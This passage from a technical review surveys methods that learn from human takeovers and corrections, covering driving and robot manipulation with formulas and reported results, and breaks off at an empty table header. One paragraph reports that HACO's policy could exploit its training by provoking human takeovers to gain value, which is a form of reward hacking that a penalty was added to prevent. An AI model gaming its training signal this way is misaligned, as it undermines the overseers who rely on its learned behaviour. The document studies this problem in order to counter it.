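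The sum runs over the actions a that the person might take. Q̂(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one.

If the person's own action is worth 5, the expected robot action is worth 3 and the effort of taking over, c, is 1, the chance of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. If c rises to 3, the chance falls to 16%. The chance also depends on the stakes. In an example from Korkmaz and Bıyık, a person is more likely to step in when the robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one.

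The formula includes the person's expectation but not the robot's actual action. This is consistent with what happened on Volvo's test track, where some drivers crashed because they expected the car to handle the obstacle. Q̂ is high for such a driver, so the probability of a takeover stays low however badly the car is about to drive.

Training doesn't require a known value function. If people choose their actions by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities:

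Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s).

MILE substitutes this into the gate and uses the policy it is training in place of π_h. A second neural network represents what the person expects from the robot. The loss gives equal weight to correctly predicting whether the person took over at each step and to assigning high probability to the person's actions during corrections.

The first part lets MILE learn from steps where the person didn't take over, without treating those steps as demonstrations. Each one implies only that the person's preferred action wasn't enough better than the expected one to justify the effort of intervening. This conclusion is weak when c is high, as it should be for a driver who has to switch off the whole system to fix a small wobble.

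On a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods improved little. MILE also came first or tied for first in four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisors in those tasks followed MILE's own gate, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have with people.

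In a study with ten participants, the gate predicted interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no intervention. Participants intervened about 30–40% of the time, so the baseline was wrong fairly often. In a car with a dozen takeovers an hour, the baseline would almost always be right and would be much harder to beat.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned the effort cost c separately for each task, from 3 in one to 150 in another, partly because the log-probabilities had different scales, so a developer can't read c as a measure of how much trouble a takeover is. They also name two other limits. The gate depends only on the current state, so it doesn't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers, and the method assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

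### Corrections that change more than the person intended

A person who pushes a robot arm to fix one thing often changes another by accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, represent the person's goal as a list of weights θ on features of the task, such as how close a cup stays to the table. If ξ_r is the robot's planned path, ξ_h the path implied by the push and Φ now the total of each feature along a path, the basic update is

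θ_new = θ + α · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

where α is a learning rate. Features that the push increased gain weight, and features that it reduced lose weight.

Suppose someone pushes a cup of coffee down towards the table, which raises closeness to the table by 0.6 but also raises tilt by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the robot adds 0.3 to the weight on closeness and 0.1 to the weight on tilt, so it learns to tilt the coffee a little. Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here leaves the weight on tilt unchanged.

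Bajcsy and colleagues tested this idea in an earlier user study and found that people taught the robot better when it learned about one feature at a time (abstract in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, 2018). However, the rule assumes that the largest change was the intended one. A driver who takes over to move slightly away from a cyclist may also brake. If the drop in speed is the larger change, the car learns only to go slower.

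Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, keep all the features but let the size of the update depend on how much the robot already knows. They replace α with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. For a single feature, the gain and the new uncertainty are

K = P·H / (H²·P + N) and P_new = (1 − K·H)·P.

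P is the variance of the current estimate, N is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections, and H is how strongly the feature responds to a change in the person's preference. If P, H and N all start at 1, the gain for the first correction is 0.5 and P falls to 0.5. The gain for the second correction is then 0.33. With noisier corrections, where N is 4, the first gain is only 0.2. A developer could use a larger N for the adaptation stage, so that the awkward first seconds count for less than the rest of the correction.

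The filter also adds a little uncertainty before each correction, because people's preferences may drift. A robot that tracks which preferences it is uncertain about can act cautiously. For example, if it has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop but not whether the owner minds coffee being carried across the table, it can avoid both the laptop and the table.

In simulation, the filter learned faster than the fixed learning rate even though the simulated users broke its assumption of unbiased noise. They corrected only the worst point on the path, moving it towards where they wanted it, so their corrections were incomplete but all in the right direction. A bias such as habitual overbraking is more serious. The formula for P_new doesn't contain the correction itself, so the filter becomes more certain with each correction, whether or not the corrections are right.

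### Corrections that no known goal explains

All of these methods assume that the robot can represent the person's goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates β for each correction and learns little from corrections that don't fit any goal it can represent.

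The estimate compares the person's push u_h with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a weight on effort. Suppose the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9. A push with a squared size of 10 gives β̂ = k / 2λ, and one with a squared size of 25 gives a sixteenth of that. The second person put a lot of effort into something other than the known features, which suggests that they cared about something else.

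Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and measured how β̂ differed between corrections that the robot's known features explained and corrections they didn't. The robot uses this difference to calculate p, the probability that the known features explain a new correction, and multiplies its usual update by p. If p is 1, it makes the full update, and if p is 0, its estimate of the goal stays the same.

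Another 12 people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. In two tasks the cup was too high, and in two it was at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Estimating β significantly reduced the gap between the robot's behaviour and what people wanted when the robot lacked the feature. It made no significant difference when the robot had the feature, so the caution did little harm. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

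This could help with discretionary takeovers, because a driving policy that can't represent a coffee stop should learn little from one. But a driver who takes an exit makes a smooth, efficient lane change, and if the policy has a feature for lane position, a preference for the right-hand lane might explain that change well.

Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem in complete demonstrations. People who kept the cup away from their own body sometimes also kept it away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop. The risk grows with the range of goals a robot can represent, because almost any single correction will fit some goal. A low β̂ can mean either that the robot lacks the right feature or that the Boltzmann model describes the person badly, and the method can't distinguish the two.

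### A gate based on progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding about stalled progress into a gate that uses the recent past:

g = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and g = β otherwise.

Here α and β are two probabilities of intervening, with α the higher one. The researchers tried horizons of 1 to 32 steps and a range of thresholds δ, and kept the combination that best balanced detecting interventions against raising false alarms. They used one setting for all tasks and participants.

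The progress gate beat the rule based on single bad actions on held-out data, but its precision was low, at 17.5%. People intervened at about 8.4% of the time steps, or about 84 in every 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, the gate flags about 290, and about 51 of those flags are correct. It therefore raises roughly 240 false alarms and misses about 33 interventions.

The flagged steps are still informative on average, since these counts imply that people intervened at about 17.5% of the steps where progress had stalled and 4.7% of the others. That difference is enough to make a simulated supervisor step in at more realistic times, but not to infer from a single stall that a person would have objected, or from a single takeover that the robot had stalled. Some of the false alarms may also just be early, since a rule that fires half a second before the person acts is counted as wrong at every step in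 between.

### Scripted supervisors

Researchers mainly use such a gate to replace people in experiments. A method may need 100,000 steps of practice on each task, repeated several times to average out chance, and few laboratories can pay people to watch all of that. Researchers therefore write scripts that determine when to take over and what to do next, such as the rule-based expert that trained TakeVLA.

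Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether supervision by scripts leads to the same conclusions as supervision by people. They ranked six methods by final success rate, using 48 training runs in which four people had supervised the methods on two tasks. They then repeated the comparison with three scripts. One used the progress gate, one took over after a single bad action, and one took over at random as often as people had. In the scripted runs, the corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded in about 50–70% of attempts.

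Only the progress gate ranked the methods in the same order as human takeovers did. HIL, a reinforcement learning method that stores corrections alongside the robot's own experience, did better with random takeovers and worse with takeovers after bad actions. The bad-action script favoured HG-DAgger, possibly because it supplies human labels when the policy's action is worst. A research group that used only that script could reasonably have overestimated how well imitation works with people.

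The exact match is limited evidence because only six methods were ranked, and two were versions of the researchers' own. A ranking also leaves out the size of the differences, so a chance result with one of the four people could swap two methods that perform about equally well. The gate was fitted to people who supervised the same kind of simulated arm, and nobody has shown that it would rank methods correctly for cars, where drivers often take over before progress stalls.

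RLIF and MILE were each tested on the kind of simulated supervisor they were designed for. RLIF's supervisors intervened mostly in response to single bad actions, as its theory assumes, and MILE's intervened according to MILE's own gate. A fairer test would run every method with several supervisor scripts, including some that contradict its assumptions, and report how much the ranking of methods changes.

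### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to all these models is that a small error in the model of the person might produce a large error in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that it can, by constructing small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported the theory.

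A simple takeover model shows how both results can hold. Let x be how much closer the car gets to the vehicle ahead than the driver would like, θ how strongly the driver minds, and c the effort of taking over. Suppose that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ·x − c,

where P is the probability of a takeover. The true values are θ = 1 and c = 2, but the developer assumes c = 2.2. If the log contains only situations with x = 1, the developer infers θ = 1.2, a modest error. If it contains only x = 0.1, the inferred value is 3, and if it contains only x = 0.01, it is 21. In general the error is 0.2 / x. It is proportional to the mistake about c, but the multiplier becomes huge when the driver's behaviour barely depends on the goal in the recorded situations.

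*Human irrationality* (2021) compared two ways of inferring a person's goal, one using the correct model of their irrationality and the other always assuming Boltzmann choice. It tested both on randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the goal easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. A driver who brakes for the nearest hazard without considering the car behind could mislead a policy in the same way.

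Jeon and colleagues accept that a robot with a bad human model may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand. But methods without an explicit model arguably have the same problem. HG-DAgger implicitly assumes that the supervisor is an expert whose every action is right, and researchers have measured ways in which this is false. An explicit model can at least include a known delay, the effort of intervening, or the chance that the takeover had nothing to do with the policy.

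Another reply is to estimate the uncertain parts of the model from data. In the example above, a log with both x = 1 and x = 0.1 is enough to recover θ and c together. Testing the model on held-out takeovers is useful but can't replace having different values of x, because with only one value in the data, the right and wrong values of c predict exactly the same number of takeovers.

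## Treating a correction as a preference over the policy's action

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the supervisor's action, on the assumption that the action was right. A developer can instead assume only that it was better than what the policy would have done in the same state. A driver who brakes too hard for a queue may still do better than a policy that was about to hold its speed. Each step of a correction then gives a training pair: the human action a_h is preferred, and the policy's proposed action a_n is rejected.

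The system obtains a_n by running the policy while the person is in control and recording the action it would have taken. But the person rejected only the behaviour they saw before taking over. The system never executes a_n during the correction, and the person usually doesn't know what it is. The interface in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* is an exception because it keeps displaying the policy's predictions and pairs each rejected one with the person's next actions from the same state.

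### From imitation to a pairwise loss

Suppose a car is closing on a queue. The policy would hold its speed with probability 0.6, brake gently with probability 0.3 and brake hard with probability 0.1. Gentle braking would be best, but the driver takes over and brakes hard. The imitation loss is

L_imitation = −ln π(a_h | s) = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

It reaches zero only if the policy always brakes hard, so training works against gentle braking as well as against holding speed. The pairwise loss compares just two actions:

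L_pair = −ln σ(β ln π(a_h | s) − β ln π(a_n | s)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options, scored by their log-probabilities. With β = 1, the sigmoid equals 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14 and the loss is 1.95.

If the policy computes a separate score for each action, training on this pair raises the score for hard braking, lowers the score for holding speed by the same amount and does not change the score for gentle braking. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.38 for gentle braking, 0.34 for hard braking and 0.28 for holding speed. The policy's most likely action is then one that the driver never demonstrated.

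Further training on the same pair would eventually make hard braking the highest-scoring action, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. If the updated car goes back on the road before then, a driver who is happy with gentle braking won't take over, so there will be no new pairs of this kind.

### Values without a task reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used pairs to train a proxy value function, which is an action value based on people's choices instead of success at the task. During a correction, their method, HACO, reduces

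Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h),

so human actions gain value and overridden ones lose it. A second rule spreads these values to states where nobody intervened, much as RLIF passes its penalty back to earlier actions. HACO uses no task reward, so an action's value comes only from the discounted value of later states, apart from a bonus for varied behaviour.

This creates a loophole, since a policy can reach high-value human actions by provoking takeovers. HACO therefore adds a penalty at the first step of each takeover. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. When they used a fixed penalty of 1, the car learned to stay where it was. They suggest that people often step in late, so a fixed penalty can fall on a correct action the car was already taking to save itself.

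HACO's penalty depends on the direction of the two actions, written as vectors of steering and acceleration:

penalty = 1 − cos(angle between a_n and a_h).

If the driver's action is (0.1, −0.5) and the policy was accelerating with (0.1, 0.5), the penalty is 1.92. If the policy was braking with (0.1, −0.3), the penalty is 0.01. The formula ignores the size of the actions, so a policy that brakes far too lightly can also receive almost no penalty.

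In a driving simulator, HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, with a person in control for just over a quarter of them. The car then completed 83% of drives on unfamiliar roads. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a hand-written reward reached 82% after a million steps, but it committed about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. HACO's car drove slowly and gave way often, because supervisors had mostly slowed it down to get it out of trouble. A policy trained on pairs can therefore pick up a supervisor's habit of braking, just as one trained on demonstrations does.

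HACO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two values grows. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a method first published in 2023, PVP, which gives the values fixed targets instead:

L_PV = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The reward-free rule then spreads the values backwards using the best action in the next state, so high values spread more easily than low ones. Once the policy has learned the human action in a takeover state, that state is worth about +1, and so is the action that led into it, even if that action was the mistake. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a similar problem in a grid world when they rewarded intervention steps and let the reward spread to earlier states.

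PVP's −1 labels therefore do little to identify the mistake made before the takeover. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) labels the last K actions before each intervention as undesirable, but this brings back the problem of choosing a fixed window.

Spreading the values still helped. With people supervising by keyboard, PVP reached 86% success after 40,000 steps, compared with 22% when Peng and colleagues switched the spreading off. HACO reached 14% in the same comparison, although its developers had reported 83% with a steering wheel. The control device, the operator or the software may therefore matter as much as the method.

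In a second simulator, replacing PVP's fixed targets with a loss like HACO's cut the success rate from 73% to 27%. Peng and colleagues explain that the values of extreme human actions grew without limit, so the policy quickly learned those actions. Fixed targets should be especially useful in the adaptation stage, when extreme steering is more likely.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch with an extended version, PVP4Real. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. They ran 20 trials of each test.

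| Robot and test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, driving along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot, avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot, avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot, emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot, following a person around a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Behavioural cloning used about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. The robot experiments didn't include HG-DAgger, so the gains may come more from collecting data through takeovers than from the preference pairs. PVP4Real also adds HG-DAgger's imitation loss and assumes that human actions are optimal, so it doesn't rely only on the weaker claim that the human's action is better than the policy's.

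### Copying one takeover to predicted states

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL; Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies each correction to states the car was predicted to reach without it. PPL shows the supervisor the car's predicted path for the next second. If the supervisor takes over, PPL predicts at each step where the car would go if it repeated the policy's action, a_n, for L more steps. It then records the supervisor's action, a_h, as preferred to a_n in the current state and in each of the L predicted states.

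Suppose a car is heading for a parked van at 10 metres per second, and the driver steers left. At ten steps per second, L = 4 covers the next four metres, where steering left is probably still better than going straight. Ten metres ahead, the car might need to brake instead, so the copied label is less reliable. A very short horizon avoids such errors but leaves out most of the dangerous states.

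Cai and colleagues proved that, for small β, the policy's shortfall relative to the human is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the copied pairs differ from those people would have produced in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the pairs differ from those the policy visits. A longer horizon L reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. The formula doesn't give the best L, so the researchers tested several values and chose 4 for driving. They used 6 for fitting a metal ring over a peg.

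With human supervisors, PPL reached 76% success after 10,000 steps, or 12 minutes, compared with 46% for PVP, 11% for HACO and 1% for EIL. The display of the predicted path may have helped people intervene earlier, but it can't fully explain PPL's lead, because PPL also did best when a neural network supervised every method using the same takeover rule. In that test, PPL reached 80% after 6,000 steps, compared with 56% for PVP after 10,000.

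PPL's training loss adds ordinary imitation to the pairwise loss. With the neural network as supervisor, the success rate was 81% with both, 42% with imitation alone and 4% with the pairwise loss alone. Zhu and colleagues found the same with LfDI. A pair shows which of two actions is better but not whether either is good, so PPL relies on imitating the human to learn which actions are good.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that PPL assumes the expert knows and performs the best action. If the driver's first jerk of the wheel is worse than the policy's action, PPL with L = 4 creates five wrong preference pairs from that one error.

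### Imitation followed by preferences in TakeAD

TakeAD applies preferences to end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network turns camera images into driving decisions. A rule-based planner took over instead of a person, and Liu and colleagues discarded takeovers in which the planner crashed, left its route or got stuck. The planner's remaining corrections should therefore have been better than the policy's actions far more reliably than a person's would be.

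Each round of training has two stages. The policy first imitates the planner's actions and the original demonstrations. It then trains on pairs that match the planner's action with the policy's current most likely action. The pairwise loss falls to zero when the planner's action becomes the most likely one, so training doesn't keep widening the gap in likelihood between the two actions.

Liu and colleagues tested the stages on the 220 simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations.

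| Training | Driving score | Routes completed on time without violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| One round, imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| One round, pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| One round, both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Four rounds, both | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Adding pairs to imitation raised the success rate by about five percentage points in the first round. Pairs alone did much better in TakeAD than in PPL, probably because TakeAD started from a policy that could already drive. Improvement stopped after the fourth round, which the researchers attribute to limits of the underlying network, such as being unable to tell whether a traffic light is red. The planner itself succeeded on 83% of routes.

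### How many pairs are the wrong way round

In the eight-person study, the human action beat the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If ties are rare, 30.1 to 48.2% of the pairs would therefore be labeled wrongly. Correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by about 40 per 100 pairs for the best participant and about four per 100 for the worst.

These shares may exaggerate the problem, because Q* assumes perfect control after the first action. Suppose an arm keeps pushing against the wrong side of a can. With perfect control afterwards, it would finish in 21 steps after one more push and in 22 steps after the operator's slightly clumsy first move backwards, so Q* ranks the push higher. But the real policy might keep pushing for another 30 steps, while the operator goes on to free the arm. The preference for backing away is then a useful label, even though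 it is wrong by Q*.

Judging whole corrections would not remove every error, since almost a third of them left the arm further from success. Some of those may still have been better than leaving the policy in control. To find out, researchers would have to restart the simulation from each takeover and let the policy continue.

Supervisor errors also appear in PVP's theory. Peng and colleagues proved that the discounted total of undesired actions during PVP's training is at most

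(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ),

where κ is the rate of undesired policy actions that the person lets pass, ε is now the person's own error rate, and ψ is the share of time the person is in control. With κ = 1%, ε = 5% and ψ = 30%, the term in brackets is 2.5%. If ε rises to 40%, it becomes 13%. The bound covers the shared driving during training, not the finished policy, which may have learned the person's errors.

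### Training with reversed pairs

None of the published experiments on HACO, PVP, PPL and TakeAD appears to reverse a known share of the preference pairs. Cai and colleagues came closest by replacing every preferred action in PPL's pairs with a random one, which reduced success from 81% to 45%. Randomising the rejected actions instead reduced it to 38%. Both results are close to the 42% from imitation alone, so randomising either action mostly removed the benefit of the pairs. Reversed pairs could do more damage, because they consistently favour the worse action.

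*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) added noise to 5, 10 and 30% of preference labels in simulated navigation and driving tasks. The learned costs became less accurate as the noise increased, though much less so in the driving tasks. The preferences didn't come from takeovers, and the highest noise level only matches that of the best operator in the robot study.

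The effect of random reversals depends on the loss. Suppose braking is better than holding speed in some situation, but a share e of the pairs favours holding speed. Fully minimising the pairwise loss gives

π(brake) / π(hold speed) = ((1 − e) / e)^(1/β).

With e = 0.4 and β = 1, braking becomes only 1.5 times as likely as holding speed. With β = 0.1, the value used in PPL and TakeAD, it becomes about 58 times as likely. PVP's squared loss gives braking an average value of 1 − 2e = 0.2 and holding speed −0.2. Braking still ranks higher, but the gap is a fifth of what clean labels would give, so other errors can more easily reverse the ranking.

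A bounded loss is more tolerant. Let z be β times the difference in log-probability between the better and the worse action, and use 1 − σ(z) as the loss for a correct pair. A reversed pair then has a loss of σ(z), and the average is

(1 − e)(1 − σ(z)) + e·σ(z) = e + (1 − 2e)(1 − σ(z)).

As long as e is below one half, the policy that minimises this loss is the same as with clean labels. But the training signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.40 for the best operator in the robot study and 0.04 for the worst.

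A loss that tolerates noise may still train a policy poorly. When Cai and colleagues tried PPL with IPO, a preference loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two actions, its success rate fell to 35%. They hadn't reversed any labels in that test, so it doesn't show how IPO would compare on noisy pairs.

These calculations assume that reversals are random and make up less than half of the pairs. A bias that supervisors share, such as braking too hard, can reverse most of the pairs in a situation, and a policy trained with any of these losses then learns the same bias.

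## Grading corrections by how the task turns out

Task success can reveal a bias that supervisors share, because it doesn't depend on whether they agree. If a robot finishes sooner when it departs from its operators' shared habit, the habit was slowing it down. Methods that use this evidence train a critic, a value function that learns from outcomes, to set how much weight each human action gets. They differ in how far the critic's estimates can override the human's actions.

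### Corrections as ordinary experience

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give corrections no special status in the critic. In their method, HIL-SERL, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and then supervises the robot while it practises. A trained classifier checks the camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The critic moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

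target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is what the policy would do there. Nothing in this formula depends on who performed the action. If an operator's push tilts a memory card in the gripper, and runs from that position usually fail, the push gets a low value and the policy learns to avoid it.

HIL-SERL does train on corrections more often than on the robot's own actions. It stores everything the robot does, including corrections, in one buffer, stores demonstrations and a second copy of the corrections in another, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. If the robot has made 10,000 steps, 500 of them corrections, and the demonstrations contain another 2,500, a correction step enters training about 4.3 times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

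HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, including memory-card insertion and timing-belt assembly. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training. The imitation policies averaged 49.7%, but two of them were trained on plain demonstrations because corrections were impractical. On the other ten tasks, HG-DAgger averaged 54% with the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation, because discounting makes earlier success worth more.

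Corrections were still important. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same algorithm inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard.

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values, especially early in training. This is probably because most recorded successes then depend on a person, so the critic's estimates reflect results the policy couldn't achieve alone. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Max-Q, a method that trains its critic on recorded outcomes. When a person rescues the robot and the task succeeds, the rescue can raise the estimated value of the mistake that made it necessary.

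### RECAP grades the robot but not the person

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains large policies that take images and language as input. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. People label each episode as a success or a failure. Each step gets a reward of −1, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty, so the value of a state that leads to success is the negative of the number of steps left.

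During fine-tuning, RECAP estimates the advantage of an action from what happens over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = (rewards over 50 steps) + V(state after 50 steps) − V(current state).

If the robot is 200 steps from finishing and 50 steps later it is 120 steps away, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30. If it is still 190 steps away after those 50 steps, the advantage is −40.

RECAP turns this number into a text label, "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the policy's new attempts counted as positive. The policy trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, so bad actions serve as examples of the negative label. When the robot is doing a task, the policy is given the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label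 in training.

RECAP exempts human corrections from this test and gives them all the positive label. If an operator's first second of control moves the robot from 200 steps away to 230, the advantage is −80, but the policy still learns the movement as a good one. Amin and colleagues found the rule useful and call it reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. They also acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

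RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. These results don't show whether the positive label for corrections helped. In two of the laundry experiments, the robot improved without any corrections. In one of them, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

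### ROVE: a penalty after the awkward part

*ROVE* adapts this approach to humanoids, whose operators often move hesitantly in the first part of a correction. It grades human actions as well as the robot's:

1. The policy works until a failure seems likely, and then an operator takes over and finishes the task. The episode has three stages: the policy's attempt, the adaptation stage, and recovery and completion.
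2. Each step costs 1. Success ends the episode with a reward of 0, and an unassisted failure ends it with −500. In a corrected episode, the penalty of −500 falls at the end of the adaptation stage.
3. A critic learns the value of each state from these rewards.
4. The critic estimates the advantage of every 16-step chunk. The top 30% get a positive label and the rest a negative one.
5. The policy trains on all the chunks with their labels. When it runs, it computes its movement under both labels and shifts towards the positive version.
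6. The new policy collects more episodes, and the process repeats.

Where the penalty falls determines which parts of the episode look like failure. Suppose the operator hesitates for 30 steps and then finishes in 80. Halfway through the hesitation, the total future reward is about −15 − 500 − 80 = −595. If the penalty had come when the operator took over, the total would be −95, and the hesitation would look like part of a good recovery. The penalty also stops the rescue from making the policy's mistake look harmless. Someone still has to judge where the adaptation stage ended. *ROVE* recommends placing the boundary slightly late rather than early, since it is better to lose a few good actions than to include bad ones.

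### Expectile value learning

An ordinary critic learns the average outcome from each state. If the data contain many clumsy attempts, the average is low, even where a good recovery is possible. *ROVE* therefore uses an expectile loss, which gives more weight to outcomes that are better than the current estimate:

loss = w · (V̂ − V(s))², with w = τ if V̂ is above V(s) and w = 1 − τ if it is below.

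V̂ is the reward over the next 16 steps plus the estimated value of the state reached. At τ = 0.5, the critic learns the average outcome, and as τ approaches 1, its estimate approaches the best outcome in the data. *ROVE* uses τ = 0.7.

Suppose half of the recorded recoveries from a state need 60 more steps and half need 160. The average value is −110. With τ = 0.7, the critic's estimate is 0.7 × (−60) + 0.3 × (−160) = −90. A slow recovery is then 70 steps worse than the estimate, compared with 50 steps worse than the average, so it is more likely to get a negative label.

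This optimism can make lucky actions look skilful. If bread sometimes drops into a toaster slot after a careless release, those lucky cases raise the estimate just as skilful ones do. The critic also can't find a recovery that nobody has performed. If every operator makes the same unnecessary detour, even the best outcome in the data includes it, and the data won't show that it is unnecessary unless a robot tries something else.

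*ROVE* estimates the value of states instead of actions so that the critic can also learn from videos of people doing the task, which contain no robot actions. The researchers recorded 180 such videos per task, half of them failures. On a held-out run, a critic trained without the videos overestimated the value of a half-erased whiteboard.

### What ROVE's results support

Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45.0% to 80.0% (9 to 16 of 20 trials), and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7% (17 to 26 of 30). The rounds added 232 whiteboard episodes and 270 toaster episodes. HG-DAgger, by contrast, did worse than demonstrations alone on both tasks.

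The evidence for where to put the penalty is much weaker. *ROVE* reports 80% success for the standard version and 50% when the penalty falls at the start of the takeover, but the 50% version also used a 50-step horizon instead of 16. With a 50-step horizon and the penalty in its usual place, success was 65%. The remaining 15-point difference is three of 20 trials and could easily be chance.

*ROVE* also did better on average than a version of RECAP that its researchers adapted to their humanoid. Both methods placed penalties the same way, but they differed in how the critic learned and in whether corrections after the adaptation stage automatically counted as positive, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of grading corrections.

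### Q-OIL: a small bonus and two critics

In HIL-SERL, the critic has to learn that a correction was useful, which can take a long time when the only reward comes at the end of the task. Q-OIL, from Teegavarapu and colleagues, speeds this up by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step of a correction. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, and task success determines whether it keeps doing so.

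A single critic would make the bonus for correction steps dangerous. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a correction takes 30 steps. With a bonus of 0.025 per step, as used in simulation, the discounted bonuses add up to about 0.65. In the worst case, the critic passes this total back to the action that provoked the takeover. Dropping an object could then get the same value as being 43 steps from certain success.

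Q-OIL therefore trains two critics with different targets:

Q_task: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt: r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′).

The policy learns from Q_opt. Both critics take the value of the next state from Q_task, which never includes a bonus, so the bonus adds 0.025 to each correction step and nothing to the mistake before it. The bonus is easy to outweigh. Where Q is about 0.8, each step of delay lowers it by 0.008, so the bonus makes up for a correction step that delays success by about three steps, but not by ten.

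In the grid-world test, the single critic's inflated values left the learner stuck. In simulated robot tasks, performance with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but performance with one critic worsened as the bonus grew.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself because people intervene less as the policy improves. It fades gradually because old corrections stay in the data. If a person controls 20% of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, corrections still make up 10% of the samples.

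In the comparison of six methods with four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. On a real one-armed robot with one supervisor, its success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the alternatives' at dropping a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Each of those tests used only 10 or 20 trials.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained policy on two-armed robots. They compared it with BC+RL, a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning that is identical to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

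| Task | Test episodes | BC+RL | Q-OIL | Time under human control in training (BC+RL / Q-OIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
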